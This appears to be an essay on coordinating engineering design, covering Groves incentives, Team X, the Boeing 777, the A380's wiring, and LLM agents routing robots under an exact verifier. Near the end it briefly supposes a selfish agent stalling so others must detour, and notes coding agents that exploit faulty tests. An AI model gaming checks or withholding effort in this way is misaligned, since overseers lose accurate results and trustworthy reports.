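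In the wing example, the coordinator would choose the thickness with the lowest total reported cost, then charge the aerodynamics agent its own true cost plus the structures agent's reported cost. If both agents are honest, the thickness is 7 and the aerodynamics agent's bill is 9 + 9 = 18. If the aerodynamics agent triples its stated cost, the thickness becomes 8.5 and its bill rises to 2.25 + 20.25 = 22.5. When the agent reports truthfully, the coordinator minimizes the same sum that the agent is charged. This is true even if the structures agent's report is false, so neither agent has to guess whether the other is honest.

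The scheme requires the company to measure each group's actual result. Groves also assumes that the divisions affect each other only through the head's decisions. That may hold for a conglomerate whose factories make unrelated products, but the aerodynamicists' choices directly change the loads on a wing's structure. The proof would apply only if the coordinator controlled every such coupling.

Arnold and colleagues write that companies don't use the Groves scheme, and that critics have noted managers can gain by coordinating their reports. If both wing agents state half their true costs, the thickness is still 7, but each agent's bill falls from 18 to 13.5. An agent that broke the agreement and told the truth would pay only 12, so the agents would have to trust each other, as members of a liars' club may well do.

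Ordinary profit sharing is simpler, and it removes the reason to lie if managers care only about their pay. *The Groves Scheme, Profit Sharing and Moral Hazard* (1984) shows that if managers also want to avoid work, profit sharing may encourage them to misreport so they can change their division's share of the capital and work less hard. A modified Groves scheme still works, at least when there is no uncertainty.

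### Holding the margin centrally

Companies can also reduce padding by keeping the margin in one place. The practitioners Meluso interviewed said systems engineers always hold back some margin to use when something goes wrong.

A central reserve can be much smaller than the separate margins it replaces. Suppose a spacecraft has 16 subsystems, and the error in each mass estimate has a standard deviation of 10 kg. If every group keeps a margin of two standard deviations, the total is 16 × 20 = 320 kg. But if the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the total mass is only 10 × √16 = 40 kg. A central reserve of 80 kg then gives the whole spacecraft a margin of two standard deviations. The saving shrinks if the errors have a common cause, such as the same optimistic assumption about a material, and in the worst case the reserve would have to be the full 320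 kg.

The groups also have to give up their private margins, which they will do only if they expect help when they need it. The group that filled its budget with disposable tests expected a cut instead. But if the reserve is too easy to draw on, a group can submit a low estimate and rely on the reserve to cover the difference. Meluso's interviewees said that when a subsystem exceeds its requirement, systems engineers usually give it some of the margin and rarely ask the group to refine its estimate.

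## Concurrent engineering at JPL, Boeing and Airbus

In concurrent engineering, groups design all the parts of a product at the same time and exchange results as they go. This makes it harder for engineers to pad estimates or hide unfinished work than if each group worked alone and handed over its results at the end. Avnet (2009), in *Socio-Cognitive Analysis of Engineering Systems Design*, contrasts concurrent engineering with the older "over the wall" approach, in which departments work separately and in sequence. But groups that work at the same time may build on each other's immature or mistaken values.

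NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) reduces this risk by putting its engineers in one room with linked spreadsheets. Boeing reduced it for its 777 airliner by assembling the airplane on a computer before making the parts. Airbus also had a computer model of its A380, but its sites used incompatible software, and workers discovered in the factory that wires didn't fit. These cases suggest that quick answers and a common model prevent many errors, as long as the model represents what can go wrong.

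### A Team X session

JPL's Advanced Projects Design Team, known as Team X, produces early designs for space missions, which scientists use in funding proposals. *The Role of Reduced Latency in Integrated Concurrent Engineering* (Chachere, Kunz and Levitt, 2009) describes a team of about 18 specialists, a facilitator and a customer representative. Each specialist is responsible for one subject, such as power, propulsion or cost. A typical study has these steps:

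1. In the first week, a few of the engineers work out the scientific requirements and the outline of the mission with the customer.
2. In the second week, the whole team meets for three sessions of three hours each. The engineers enter their design choices in spreadsheets that their departments have prepared in advance.
3. Each engineer publishes results to a shared database of nearly 4,000 variables, and the other engineers' spreadsheets draw on the values they need.
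4. Large screens show the spacecraft's total mass and cost, its path and its shape. When a value causes a problem, the engineers concerned gather for a short "sidebar" conversation while everyone else keeps working.
5. The facilitator suggests some of these conversations and tells the room about important changes. The customer's representative has the final say on anything that affects the mission's scientific goals.
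6. Over the next two weeks, the engineers finish and document the design, mostly working separately.

Sidebars are useful when several choices depend on each other in a loop. For example, the power engineer may need the propulsion system's requirements, the propulsion engineer may need the spacecraft's trajectory, and the trajectory engineer may need to know about the power system. If they worked in separate offices, they could keep sending each other revised values indefinitely. In a sidebar, they can settle all three choices together.

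Meeting more often would not be enough by itself. If groups react to each other so strongly that their errors grow with each round, holding rounds every minute instead of every week makes the errors grow faster. Three engineers can avoid these rounds by treating their choices as one problem.

Avnet studied a similar team, the Mission Design Laboratory at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. He mapped 682 dependencies among 172 design parameters and found that the parameters were tightly coupled. But if the engineers started by assuming a budget for each discipline, they could make most of the remaining choices in sequence, then repeat the sequence with better assumptions. They still had to settle only a small group of choices together, mainly about communications, the flight path and mission operations.

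Team X's engineers exchange single values, whereas Toyota's exchange ranges. One engineer's change can therefore undo another's work, but the second engineer usually finds out within minutes.

### Why quick answers shorten a study

Chachere and colleagues report that Team X cut the time for a study from nine months to about three weeks, and its variable cost by more than two thirds. The steps they describe add up to four weeks, which is roughly a tenth of the old time. That is far short of the "several orders of magnitude" they mention elsewhere.

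Their explanation is *response latency*, the delay between asking a question and getting an answer good enough to continue working. Suppose a task has 100 steps, and each requires some work, w, followed by a wait, d, for information from someone else. The total time is

T = 100 × (w + d).

| Work per step | Wait per step | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 day | 40 weeks |
| 1 minute | 1 day | 20 weeks |
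| 1 day | 1 minute | 20 weeks |
| 1 minute | 1 minute | About 3 hours |

In this example, a company that buys faster software but still takes a day to answer questions only halves the time. The numbers are illustrative, and real engineers usually have other projects to work on while they wait. Shorter waits therefore shorten a project more than they reduce its labor. Team X's members can answer quickly because they do nothing else during a session, so their other projects wait.

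Engineers also have to be reliably available to give quick answers, because one missing engineer can hold up everyone else. If each of 18 engineers is available 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, all of them are available about 83 percent of the time. If each is available 90 percent of the time, the figure falls to 15 percent.

Chachere and colleagues surveyed participants about delays in similar sessions at Stanford University, where mostly inexperienced teams designed buildings. Respondents estimated that they waited an average of one minute for a reply and two minutes for a decision. Their worst waits averaged about three minutes for a reply and four for a decision. Only about a third of participants responded, but the researchers also saw replies at Team X take between a few seconds and a few minutes.

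Preparation accounts for some of the speed. JPL's departments work out their methods beforehand, which brings "rocket science" closer to "paint by numbers." This is possible for an early design of a familiar kind of mission. Chachere and colleagues expect sessions to stall if the participants disagree about the goals or the procedure, and to fail if they disagree about both.

### What people notice in the room

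Team X's engineers listen for words that concern their own subsystems, and sometimes correct mistakes they overhear, including some that the spreadsheets alone would miss. In one session, the team leader noticed while discussing a new item that its value hadn't appeared in the shared data, and the engineer responsible repaired the link. The leader may still have to announce a major change several times before everyone acts on it.

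Chachere and colleagues also saw a facilitator discover that one engineer was using much larger safety factors than the others, which protected that engineer's subsystems from scrutiny. The facilitator discussed this with the engineer in private. Such padding is harder to find when a group shares only a final estimate, because nobody can compare its assumptions with those of other groups. One incident can't show how often Team X catches padding.

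Avnet tested whether engineers come to see a design in the same way during a session. Before and after 12 sessions at Goddard, he asked them to pick the major influences on the design from a list of about 20. He then scored each pair's agreement as

2 × (choices in common) / (total choices made by both).

If one engineer picks four items, another picks six, and they have three in common, the score is 2 × 3/10 = 0.6. Random answers would score about 0.44 on average. In 11 of the 12 sessions, the team's average agreement was at least as high afterward as before.

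The pattern of agreement changed most when the mission used immature technology, presumably because the engineers had more to learn. It also changed more when the engineers mainly reported needing to talk to colleagues whose work was connected to theirs. In *A Network‐Based Analysis of Team Coordination and Shared Cognition in Systems Engineering*, Avnet (2016) concludes that team members learn most from each other under these conditions. But the link with communication is only a correlation, and in the earlier study it disappeared for the full set of sessions when he measured the match between expected and reported conversations differently.

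Agreement isn't always a good sign, either. Avnet's surveys couldn't establish whether what the engineers came to agree on was true, and Chachere and colleagues warn that fast-moving teams may fall into groupthink and stop examining alternatives. A JPL cost group used Team X's output to build a model that predicted the final costs of seven completed missions to within 5 percent. This is some evidence that the team's cost estimates are sound, but it doesn't show whether the team overlooked better designs.

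### The Boeing 777's digital assembly

Team X designs missions only in outline, but an aircraft company also has to make sure that thousands of physical parts fit together. *The Boeing 777* (Glende, 1997) describes how Boeing approached this for a large twin-engine airliner that it began developing in 1990 and first delivered in 1995. Glende was the program's chief engineer for systems, so he knew the program from the inside and had an interest in its reputation.

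On earlier airplanes, parts that collided or didn't fit in the factory had been a major reason for design changes, which cost more the later they came. Boeing aimed to halve changes, errors and rework by organizing the work into "design-build teams," each responsible for one area of the airplane. At the peak there were 238 teams. Each had members from engineering, manufacturing, purchasing, maintenance support, quality assurance and finance, and often from suppliers and airlines. A manufacturing specialist could therefore object to a part while it was still a drawing, before the factory bought the tools to make it.

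All the teams used CATIA, a 3D design program, on about 2,200 workstations. An engineer started with a simple outline of the space a part would occupy and gradually refined it into a model accurate enough for manufacturing. Throughout, the engineer had to share the current version with the other teams.

Boeing called the next step digital preassembly. Engineers combined the models on a computer and searched for *clashes*, places where two parts would occupy the same space. A hydraulic line and a floor beam can each meet every requirement and still run through each other. Neither designer would see the problem without a model that contained both parts.

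Each designer was responsible for running these searches and responding to comments from other teams. A separate group called Zone Management independently reviewed each region of the airplane, including in five formal rounds during the two-year design phase. Its reviewers considered whether workers could install a part and whether mechanics could later reach it. *The BOEING 777*, a summary from Boeing, describes a viewing program called FlyThru that let engineers move through as many as 1,500 models at once.

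This check is stronger than most that aerospace engineers use for mass estimates. A group could report any mass it liked, but other groups could test its model of a pipe against their own parts.

Glende reports that changes and fit problems fell by about 60 to 90 percent compared with the Boeing 767, an earlier airliner. On a typical 777, workers had to redo four or five of about 1,700 hydraulic lines because of poor fit. On an airplane designed without digital models, they had to redo hundreds. (A widely copied claim that change requests fell from 6,000 to 600 appears in a case study titled *Boeing 777*, but without a clear source.)

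Engineers initially needed about 60 percent more effort to produce a digital model than an equivalent two-dimensional drawing, partly because the computers sometimes took minutes to respond. Boeing later cut the extra effort to less than 10 percent. Glende projected overall savings of 15 to 20 percent in the cost of the program.

Digital preassembly didn't end all rework. Glende acknowledges that teams sometimes spent many hours refining an installation and then had to start again because a requirement or analysis arrived late. The digital airplane also showed parts at their intended sizes, but real parts vary, and at the 777 factory some of this variation still went unnoticed until final assembly.

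### The Airbus A380's wires

Airbus built the A380, a double-deck airliner, with nose sections from France, fuselages from Germany, wings from Britain and tails from Spain. Like Boeing, Airbus had a central computer model of the airplane, which it called the digital mock-up. The wiring was particularly complicated, with 98,000 wires and 40,000 connectors.

According to The Seattle Times' *Airbus superjumbo mess not just tangled in wires* (2006), Airbus's chief executive asked engineers in all four countries to use the new CATIA 5. Engineers in Germany resisted and kept using CATIA 4. Tom Williams, the company's head of production, said that they entered their work in the mock-up in ways that distorted the results, and that Airbus was "just storing up a long-term problem."

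The same article describes CATIA 4 as able to display only two dimensions. This seems doubtful, because Boeing's engineers had used CATIA to make solid three-dimensional models in the early 1990s. The problem was more likely that data didn't transfer properly between the versions. AirInsight, a trade publication, blames incompatible software.

The errors became obvious after production began in mid-2004. Workers found that some wires didn't reach from the nose to the main part of the fuselage. Others were too thick for bends that the design software had shown as possible. In AIN's *Airbus gets to grips with wire woes* (2006), Williams added that brackets didn't fit where the mock-up had shown they would, and walls stood where it had shown open space. A cable running the length of the airplane could be half a meter too short.

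Using the same software everywhere might not have prevented all of this. The A380 contained a lot of aluminum wire, and Williams explained that bends shorten aluminum wires more than copper ones, which the models hadn't properly taken into account. If both sites had used the same faulty model, they would have calculated the same wrong length. For example, if each bend uses 1 cm more wire than the model predicts, a wire with 50 bends will be half a meter short, even though the error at any single bend is small enough to ignore.

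Airbus also kept changing the design. It had underestimated how much airlines' requirements would vary. Andreas Fehring, an Airbus quality expert, told Kingsley-Jones of *Flight International* that flight tests could lead to wiring changes. A wire bundle that was correct when an engineer designed it might therefore be wrong by the time a worker installed it.

Airbus nevertheless said that the mock-up was the root cause, beyond the complexity of the wiring itself, according to domain-b's *Airbus confirms further A380 delay and launches company restructuring plan* (2006). The German broadcaster DW reported that engineers in Hamburg would have to learn the software used in Toulouse, the site of the main assembly line.

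None of these accounts suggests that engineers released wiring they knew wouldn't fit. Their software showed workable routes, so they had good reason to approve them. But some people may not have been open about the problem once it appeared. The Seattle Times reported that Airbus played it down for two years and that a French union leader accused the Germans of hiding it to save German jobs. Such concealment would resemble the silence of the liars' club, but the article offers no proof of the charge, and the union leader also wanted Germany to bear most of the company's restructuring.

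### Two years and €4.8 billion

China Daily's *EADS says A380 jet to be delayed a year* (2006) includes delivery forecasts from Airbus and its parent company, EADS, that show how quickly the problem grew.

| Year | Deliveries planned before June 2006 | Forecast in June 2006 | Forecast in October 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 25 | 9 | 1 |
| 2008 | 35 | 28 | 13 |
| 2009 | 45 | 40 | 25 |

Over the three years, the total fell from 105 airplanes to 39. Airbus delivered the first one in October 2007, 18 months late according to DW's *Delayed Arrivals*. The program as a whole was about two years behind.

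AviationPros' *Airbus Struggles to Turn Page on Crisis Year* (2006) puts the loss in forecast profits at €4.8 billion, or $6.4 billion. The Seattle Times gives $6.1 billion over four years, which is probably the same estimate at an earlier exchange rate. These figures cover the whole delay, not just replacing wires. FedEx canceled its order for 10 airplanes.

The repairs were slow because many wires ran behind air-conditioning ducts and other equipment, and workers had to record every change in both the production records and the design model. Airbus sent more than 1,000 engineers from Hamburg to Toulouse. In a Hamburg hangar, other engineers worked at folding tables near an unfinished airplane so that workers could explain problems to them directly. This gave Airbus the short response times of a Team X session, but only after it had built the airplanes.

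Airbus planned for its sites to share a common design platform from the 26th airplane onward, according to AviationPros' *A380's Wiring Fix for Just One Plane, Not Whole Fleet*. Workers were largely wiring the earlier airplanes by hand.

### Differences between the checks

The three organizations all compared one group's work with another's, but at different times and with models of different quality.

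| | Subject of the check | Time of the check | Common model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team X | Whether the subsystems' values fit together and stay within the mission's limits | During the design sessions | A shared database and linked spreadsheets |
| Boeing 777 | Clashes between parts, and access for assembly and repair | Throughout the design phase, before release to the factory | One digital airplane, with all teams using CATIA |
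| Airbus A380 | Whether wires, brackets and walls fit together | In the mock-up during design, then physically during assembly | A digital mock-up containing distorted data from some sites |

At Airbus, the distorted data could make a wire and its surroundings appear to match in the mock-up when they wouldn't fit in the airplane, so comparing the parts would not always have revealed the problem. In collaborative optimization, the coordinator can at least see the mismatch between the disciplines' values.

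The 777's teams guarded against this kind of error by all working from the same digital definition of the airplane and having a separate group review how the parts fitted together. Team X's engineers can also question a number aloud when it seems wrong, although their designs contain far less detail than an airliner's.

### What three cases can establish

These two successes and one failure have no control group, because no company built the same airliner both with and without a shared model. The choice of cases is also biased. Boeing had reason to publicize the 777, and reporters investigated the A380 because it was late. A manufacturer that used incompatible software and still finished on time would have received little coverage.

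The savings in the 777's total cost are the least certain result. Glende compared a projection with what the program would have cost under Boeing's old methods, which nobody could observe. The reduction in rework is more convincing. The 777 and the 767 differed in many ways, so the exact percentage means little. But digital preassembly searches directly for parts that don't fit, so it very likely helped reduce the number of badly fitting hydraulic lines from hundreds to four or five.

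The JPL figures come from comparing older and newer studies by the same laboratory, where Team X has completed hundreds of studies. Study time fell by about 90 percent, a reduction too large and consistent to be luck. The share that came from quicker answers is unknown, because JPL introduced the room, the database, the prepared spreadsheets and the dedicated staff together. Under the formula for response latency, shorter waits alone could cut the total by 90 percent only if waiting had taken up at least 90 percent of the original time.

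The A380 shows that parts can pass the checks in each site's software and still not fit together. One case isn't enough to estimate how often incompatible software leads to a two-year delay.

A shared model doesn't guarantee that parts will fit well either. FlightGlobal reported that for its next airliner, the 787, Boeing combined all the suppliers' designs in one CATIA model and assembled the airplane virtually before building it. According to AirInsight, some of the real fuselage sections still fitted badly.

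## Language-model agents that each route some of the robots

In *Local Work, Global Progress* (Ilin and Richtárik, 2026), each AI agent plans routes for a few robots. A program looks for collisions between the routes of different agents, and the agents involved see those collisions before they plan again. Boeing's engineers worked in a similar way when they searched a shared digital airplane for parts that overlapped and moved them before the factory made them.

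With these reports, teams of three language-model agents found collision-free plans in all 40 runs. Without the reports, teams succeeded in only 2 of 20 runs, even though a program still checked every proposal against the whole plan. Ilin and Richtárik also proved how quickly such a team improves under conditions that include an exact check of the whole plan and agents that really try to improve it.

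### Nine robots on a grid

Nine robots have to cross a 16-by-16 grid with walls. At each time step, or tick, a robot moves one cell or waits. Two robots collide if they occupy the same cell at the same tick, or if they swap cells. Three agents each write the complete list of moves for three of the robots. All three agents run GPT-OSS-120B, a model with downloadable weights that OpenAI released in 2025.

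The score for the whole plan is a loss, F, so lower is better. Each robot that reaches its goal adds its arrival tick to F, and each one that doesn't adds 148 plus its remaining distance. Every collision adds 100. The lowest possible loss is 144 on the first of two maps and 147 on the second.

A conventional route-planning program found those best plans, so this task doesn't require a language model. Ilin and Richtárik first considered using software, but nobody knows the best possible version of a large program, and good programmers deliberately keep its modules loosely coupled. With robots, they could measure exactly how far each team's plan was from the best one.

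### One round of work

1. The coordinator freezes the current plan, and every agent works from the same copy.
2. Each agent privately looks for better routes for its own robots and may give up to three answers. A program scores each answer on the agent's local objective plus a correction.
3. The agent proposes its best answer, or keeps its current routes if it found nothing better.
4. A verifier puts each proposal into the frozen plan by itself and calculates F for all nine robots.
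5. The coordinator accepts improving proposals that can't interfere with each other. It also records any new collisions, including those in rejected proposals, and the agents concerned see them in the next round.

Two proposals that each improve the plan alone can make it worse together. Suppose the loss is 2, and either of two robots could lower it to 1 by taking a shortcut. If both take it, they collide and the loss rises to 3. Any two agents' robots might collide on these maps, so the basic method accepts only the best proposal in each round.

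The loss can never rise under these rules, so the team can't keep cycling through the same designs, as the satellite groups did, but it can still get stuck on a bad plan.

### Corrections and difference rewards

Suppose robots A and B belong to different agents and will collide if both set off at once. B would arrive at tick 2 if it left immediately and at tick 3 if it waited, so an agent that looks only at B's arrival time prefers to send it immediately. Once the correction adds 100 for the collision, leaving immediately scores 102 and waiting scores 3.

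In general, let u be a candidate set of routes for agent b. Its true effect on the plan is

f(u) = F(plan with b's routes replaced by u) − F(current plan).

The exact correction is whatever the agent's local objective, L, leaves out:

R(u) = f(u) − [L(u) − L(current routes)].

Adding R to the local change gives the true change. The correction has to differ from one candidate to another, because adding the same number to every candidate wouldn't change the agent's choice. (The prices in target cascading are an older form of correction.)

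Researchers on reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards, faced the same problem in the 1990s. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer (1999) asked how to turn a goal for a whole system into a separate reward for each agent. One of their solutions is a *difference reward*, which equals the system's score minus the score the system would have had with that agent's part set to a fixed default.

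The agent can't affect the second score, so any choice that raises its reward raises the system's score by the same amount. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* describes this as a property of every reward that subtracts a term the agent's own move doesn't affect. Ilin and Richtárik's f(u) has the same form, except that it measures a loss and compares the candidate with the agent's current routes instead of with a default.

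Rewarding every agent with the system's score would also align their goals, but an agent in a large group would have trouble telling its own effect from everyone else's. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* compared this reward with difference rewards in a simulation where agents choose which night to visit a bar. Agents reached the best attendance pattern with both rewards, but with the system's score they took 1,250 simulated weeks in one version and 6,500 in another, 5 times and more than 30 times as long as with difference rewards.

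The routing agents avoid most of this confusion because the other agents' routes stay frozen while an agent searches. Their difficulty is that each agent starts out knowing nothing about the other agents' robots. When the verifier finds a collision, the agent's next prompt describes it and gives the other robot's position at every tick. An agent therefore learns the routes only of robots that have already collided with one of its own in some check.

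In one run, robot 1 and another agent's robot 8 swapped cells at tick 11. An earlier check had reported the swap to robot 1's agent, which moved the robot to a different route with the same arrival time. The agent's local score didn't change, but the loss for the whole plan fell from 244 to 144, the lowest possible.

Corrections also take effort to obtain. In a separate test, Ilin and Richtárik had a program choose how to run database queries, either by learning from earlier queries or by measuring the options in advance. Learning took 35 percent less time than measuring when a few slow cases kept recurring, and 64 percent more when they rarely recurred.

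### How fast the gap closes

The gap, Δ, is the difference between the current loss and the lowest possible loss. Ilin and Richtárik proved that after K rounds the expected gap is at most

(1 − α)ᴷ Δ₀ + (B/α)[1 − (1 − α)ᴷ], where α = μq/κ.

Here Δ₀ is the starting gap and B is the progress a round can lose to errors in the corrections. The other constants describe the task, the agents and the merging.

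| Constant | Meaning | Value on the first map |
|---|---|---|
| μ | The best improvements the agents could make separately, added together, as a share of the gap | At least 0.43 when a round began |
| q | The share of the available improvement that an agent finds in one private search | 0.66 on average |
| κ | The number of groups needed so that no two agents in the same group can interfere | 3 |

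Suppose the gap is 100. With μ = 0.43, the agents could remove at least 43 between them by changing one part at a time. They find 66 percent of that, or about 28.4. The coordinator accepts the best of the three proposals, which must provide at least a third of that 28.4, or about 9.5. So the gap shrinks by about 9.5 percent a round when the corrections are exact.

Longer private searches can improve only q. Even perfect searches, with q = 1, would raise the rate to just 14.3 percent.

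At 9.5 percent a round, the team would need about 50 rounds to reduce the starting gap of 1,332 to 9, the target for stopping early. The real teams took an average of 7.3 rounds on the first map, partly because μ was usually much higher than 0.43, its worst value in any round. The best proposal also usually provided far more than a third of the total improvement. When Ilin and Richtárik used the values from each round, the average rate was about 25 percent.

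The 9.5 percent isn't a strict guarantee either, because the theorem requires a value of q that holds, on average, from every plan the team reaches, and 0.66 is an average over all the searches. The agents found more than 90 percent of the available improvement in the first round but less than half from the fifth round on.

If the corrections are wrong, the gap is guaranteed to shrink only to a floor of B/α. On the first map, the correction for a proposal was wrong by 45.5 on average. An error that size in every round would put the floor at about 480, large enough to allow four collisions. But the average error fell from about 100 in the first round, equivalent to one unknown collision, to a few units by the sixth or seventh, and the teams finished with an average gap of 5.9.

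Ilin and Richtárik also recalculated the bound with the measured values from each round. The bound held in every round, but it ended at 254 on the first map, which made it little use for predicting the final plan. Accounting for how much the accepted proposals actually contributed lowered it to 27.5. These calculations use measurements from the same runs, so they are better for explaining the progress than for forecasting it.

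Ilin and Richtárik showed the floor more clearly in a simpler artificial task, where they added a fixed error to every correction. Small errors did no harm because the best candidate still scored best. Larger errors left average gaps of 3 and 30, and searching four times as long made essentially no difference.

Results on the same task showed that agents should work alone for longer when exchanging results uses more resources. If an exchange counted as zero steps, one private step per round gave the lowest total of the options tested. The best number was 16 if an exchange counted as 5 steps, and 64 if it counted as 20.

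### What the corrections changed

Ilin and Richtárik compared the teams with a single agent that saw all nine robots and replaced one route per answer. They also ran three such agents in parallel and accepted the best answer in each round. The table shows 20 runs of each method per map, or 10 for the team without corrections. "Safe" means every robot arrived without a collision.

| Method | Safe runs | Average final gap, maps 1 and 2 | Average search time in seconds, maps 1 and 2 |
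|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 39 of 40 | 12.0 and 19.5 | 613 and 538 |
| Three single agents in parallel | 37 of 40 | 18.9 and 21.6 | 326 and 326 |
| Team, one proposal accepted per round | 40 of 40 | 5.9 and 7.2 | 481 and 482 |
| Team, best combination accepted | 40 of 40 | 5.4 and 12.8 | 340 and 310 |
| Team, all proposals accepted unchecked | 39 of 40 | 5.0 and 10.1 | 601 and 424 |
| Team without corrections | 2 of 20 | 313.1 and 181.4 | 326 and 178 |

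The uncorrected agents did their own parts well. On the first map, they delivered every robot in every run, and without the collision penalties their average gap would have been only 3.1. All the remaining collisions were between robots of different agents.

The verifier penalized each of these collisions by 100. But delivering a robot by a shortest route improves the score by 148, so a proposal that delivered three robots could improve the plan even if it caused a collision. In 13 of the 20 runs, every agent then had the best possible routes by its own score, and the plan stopped changing with the collisions still in it. The verifier's exact check could reject a worse plan but couldn't help the agents find improvements.

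The case for using a team is weaker. A single agent was almost always safe, and the team's plans on the first map had an average loss only about 4 percent lower than the single agent's. On the second map, the team's advantage was clear in the median but not in the average. The team also needed more answers on the first map (47 versus 28) and cost more per run ($0.23 versus $0.16).

The team's advantage over a single agent depended heavily on the single agent's prompt. With an earlier prompt, the single agent rewrote all nine routes in every answer and produced a safe plan in 1 of 10 runs, while the team succeeded in all 10. When Ilin and Richtárik let the single agent change one route at a time, it succeeded in 9. Much of the difficulty therefore came from the length of each answer, which a single agent can reduce without a team.

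Changing the prompt also helped. Six single-agent runs with the earlier prompt had stalled with one collision left, after 90 unsuccessful answers in total. Ilin and Richtárik then showed the model a table of every robot's position at every tick, and 21 of 60 new answers improved those plans.

### Merging more than one proposal

Accepting one proposal per round wastes work. In 143 of the 236 rounds in which the basic teams made progress, at least one rejected proposal would also have improved the plan. Ilin and Richtárik therefore let the coordinator test every combination of the three proposals (at most seven) and accept the best.

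This version accepted an average of 1.7 proposals per productive round and finished about 30 percent sooner. The theorem still applies, because the best combination is at least as good as the best single proposal. Six of its 20 runs on the second map stopped short of the target, compared with one run of the basic team, although the difference could be chance. The new merging rule didn't reject any improvements in those runs. The agents either found none or proposed routes that hit robots they didn't yet know about.

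Another version accepted every changed part without checking the result first. It made the plan worse in 69 of 333 rounds and was not significantly faster than accepting one proposal at a time. Its final plans were still good, partly because the coordinator kept the best plan found so far.

The agents interfered with each other most at the start, when nearly all of them changed their routes at once. On the first map, 34 of the 58 pairs of improving proposals conflicted in the first round. Once a plan was safe, usually no more than one agent could find an improvement, so there was little to coordinate.

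Twenty agents would produce over a million combinations to test. Ilin and Richtárik suggest starting with the best group of proposals that can't interfere with each other, then adding others one at a time as long as the loss falls. This keeps the guarantee with far fewer checks.

### Eighteen robots on two floors

For a larger task, Ilin and Richtárik treated the two maps as floors of one building, with nine robots and three agents on each. The basic team of six agents had a median search time of 595 seconds and a median final gap of 11, compared with 1,200 seconds and 22.5 for a single agent responsible for both floors. Six single agents working in parallel had medians of 511 seconds and 15.5. All three methods were safe in every run, but the team without corrections was never safe.

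This is weak evidence about larger coupled designs. Robots on different floors never meet, so the larger task has no new interactions, and Ilin and Richtárik could assemble the team's results from its earlier runs on each map. Pairing the recorded runs of two single agents in the same way, one on each floor, gives a median time of about 575 seconds, slightly less than the team's, and a median gap of 17. The team's plans are still better, but it is no longer faster when the single agents also divide the building by floor.

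### Traps that only a joint change can escape

The theorem assumes that whenever the plan could be better, at least one agent can improve it alone. This assumption fails in a *single-block trap*, where the plan could be better but no agent can improve it by changing only its own block (the part it owns). For example, two software modules may need a new format for the data they exchange. Changing either module alone breaks the program, so an exact check rejects each change, even though making both together would be an improvement.

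The wing example has a similar trap. Suppose both agents' copies of the thickness are 4, and the coordinator adds 100 to the total cost whenever the copies differ. The current cost is 36, and moving both copies to 7 would lower it to 18. But the cost is at least 100 if only the aerodynamics agent changes its copy, and at least 136 if only the structures agent does. Even perfect corrections would therefore lead both agents to keep their copies at 4. Target cascading can avoid this trap because it allows the copies to differ at first.

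Six of the basic team's 40 runs ended in single-block traps. All six plans were within 3 of the best loss and had already met the target, so the traps did little harm. They could do more harm in another design.

Ilin and Richtárik suggest two solutions, which they haven't tested. Each agent could submit several alternatives, including some that don't help by themselves, so the coordinator could look for pairs that help together. Or, when progress stops, the coordinator could temporarily give two agents' parts to one agent. The second idea resembles a sidebar at JPL.

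### Honest agents and an exact check

The agents have little opportunity to exaggerate. An engineer can report a padded mass, but a routing agent submits its robots' moves, which a program simulates. The program also calculates the corrections, so an agent can't invent a limit to make the others give way.

The method still depends on cooperation. An agent that cared only about its own robots' arrival times could keep proposing its current routes. The verifier always lets an agent leave its part unchanged, so the others would have to make all the detours, much as the structures agent gave in when the aerodynamics agent kept repeating 10. The coordinator would see only that the first agent had found no improvement. Wolpert and Tumer also rely on choosing what each artificial agent pursues, so they don't need auctions or other mechanisms to encourage honesty.

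The guarantee also covers only what F measures. If F left out battery life, a team could reach the lowest loss even if its robots ran out of power halfway. Agents that exploit a faulty check, as some coding agents do with their tests, would make this worse. Few engineering projects have a check as complete as this one, which simulates every move of every robot with very little compute.

### When dividing a task helps

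Other research from 2026 suggests that adding agents often brings little benefit. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, gave teams of one to five agents programming projects with 20 subtasks each. They compared the results with Amdahl's law, a formula from computing for the greatest possible speedup with s workers:

speedup = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s],

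where p is the share of the work that can proceed in parallel. With five agents, the limit is about 3.6 times for p = 0.9, 1.7 times for p = 0.5 and 1.2 times for p = 0.2. The teams' speedups followed this order. Teams gained most when the subtasks were largely independent, though they usually fell short of the limit, and gained almost nothing when most subtasks had to wait for others.

A team may also do better simply because it makes more calls to the model. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) held the total number of calls fixed and found no advantage for a team with roles such as planner and critic. The routing results are a little more favorable to teams. On the first map, the team that merged combinations produced better plans on average than the three parallel agents, with about 36 answers per run compared with their 39. Most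 of the difference in plan quality came from one parallel run that ended with two collisions.

Working together can also make agents perform worse. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) found that models did worse in pairs on tasks that each could solve alone, by an amount that depended on the type of task and the models' ability. In *CooperBench* (2026), two coding agents generally did worse than one agent given both of their tasks. In a small follow-up, the success rate fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30.0 percent with four. If each extra agent added an independent, equally difficult task that also had to succeed, the rate would be expected to fall to about 57 percent with three agents and 47 percent with four, so coordination probably accounts for part of the decline.

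Agents can be good at their tasks without being good at coordinating. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) tested six teams that each combined different models. Their coordination scores averaged 3.3 percentage points lower than those of the same models working with copies of themselves, although most of the mixed teams did better on the basic tasks.

Copies of one model can sometimes agree without discussion. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026) had robots choose destinations on a grid. When several robots chose the same one, each robot's model independently named the robot that should get it. For five of the seven models tested, the copies agreed on the first attempt in more than 90 percent of conflicts.

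In one example, the first robot is 3 steps from the contested goal and 5 from its alternative, while the second is 4 steps from the contested goal and 8 from its alternative. A fixed rule that favors the first robot makes the team finish in 8 steps. Both models gave the goal to the second robot, so the team could finish in 5. With each of the seven models, teams finished sooner on average than with the fixed rule. But the prompt gave every robot the same information and the same payoff for each outcome, so none of them could gain by insisting on its own choice.

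## AI agents designing molecules, robots and rocket engines

People who design drugs and machines rely on statistical predictions, simulations and engineering rules because they have no exact check like the routing team's. Each of these methods covers only part of what the product has to do.

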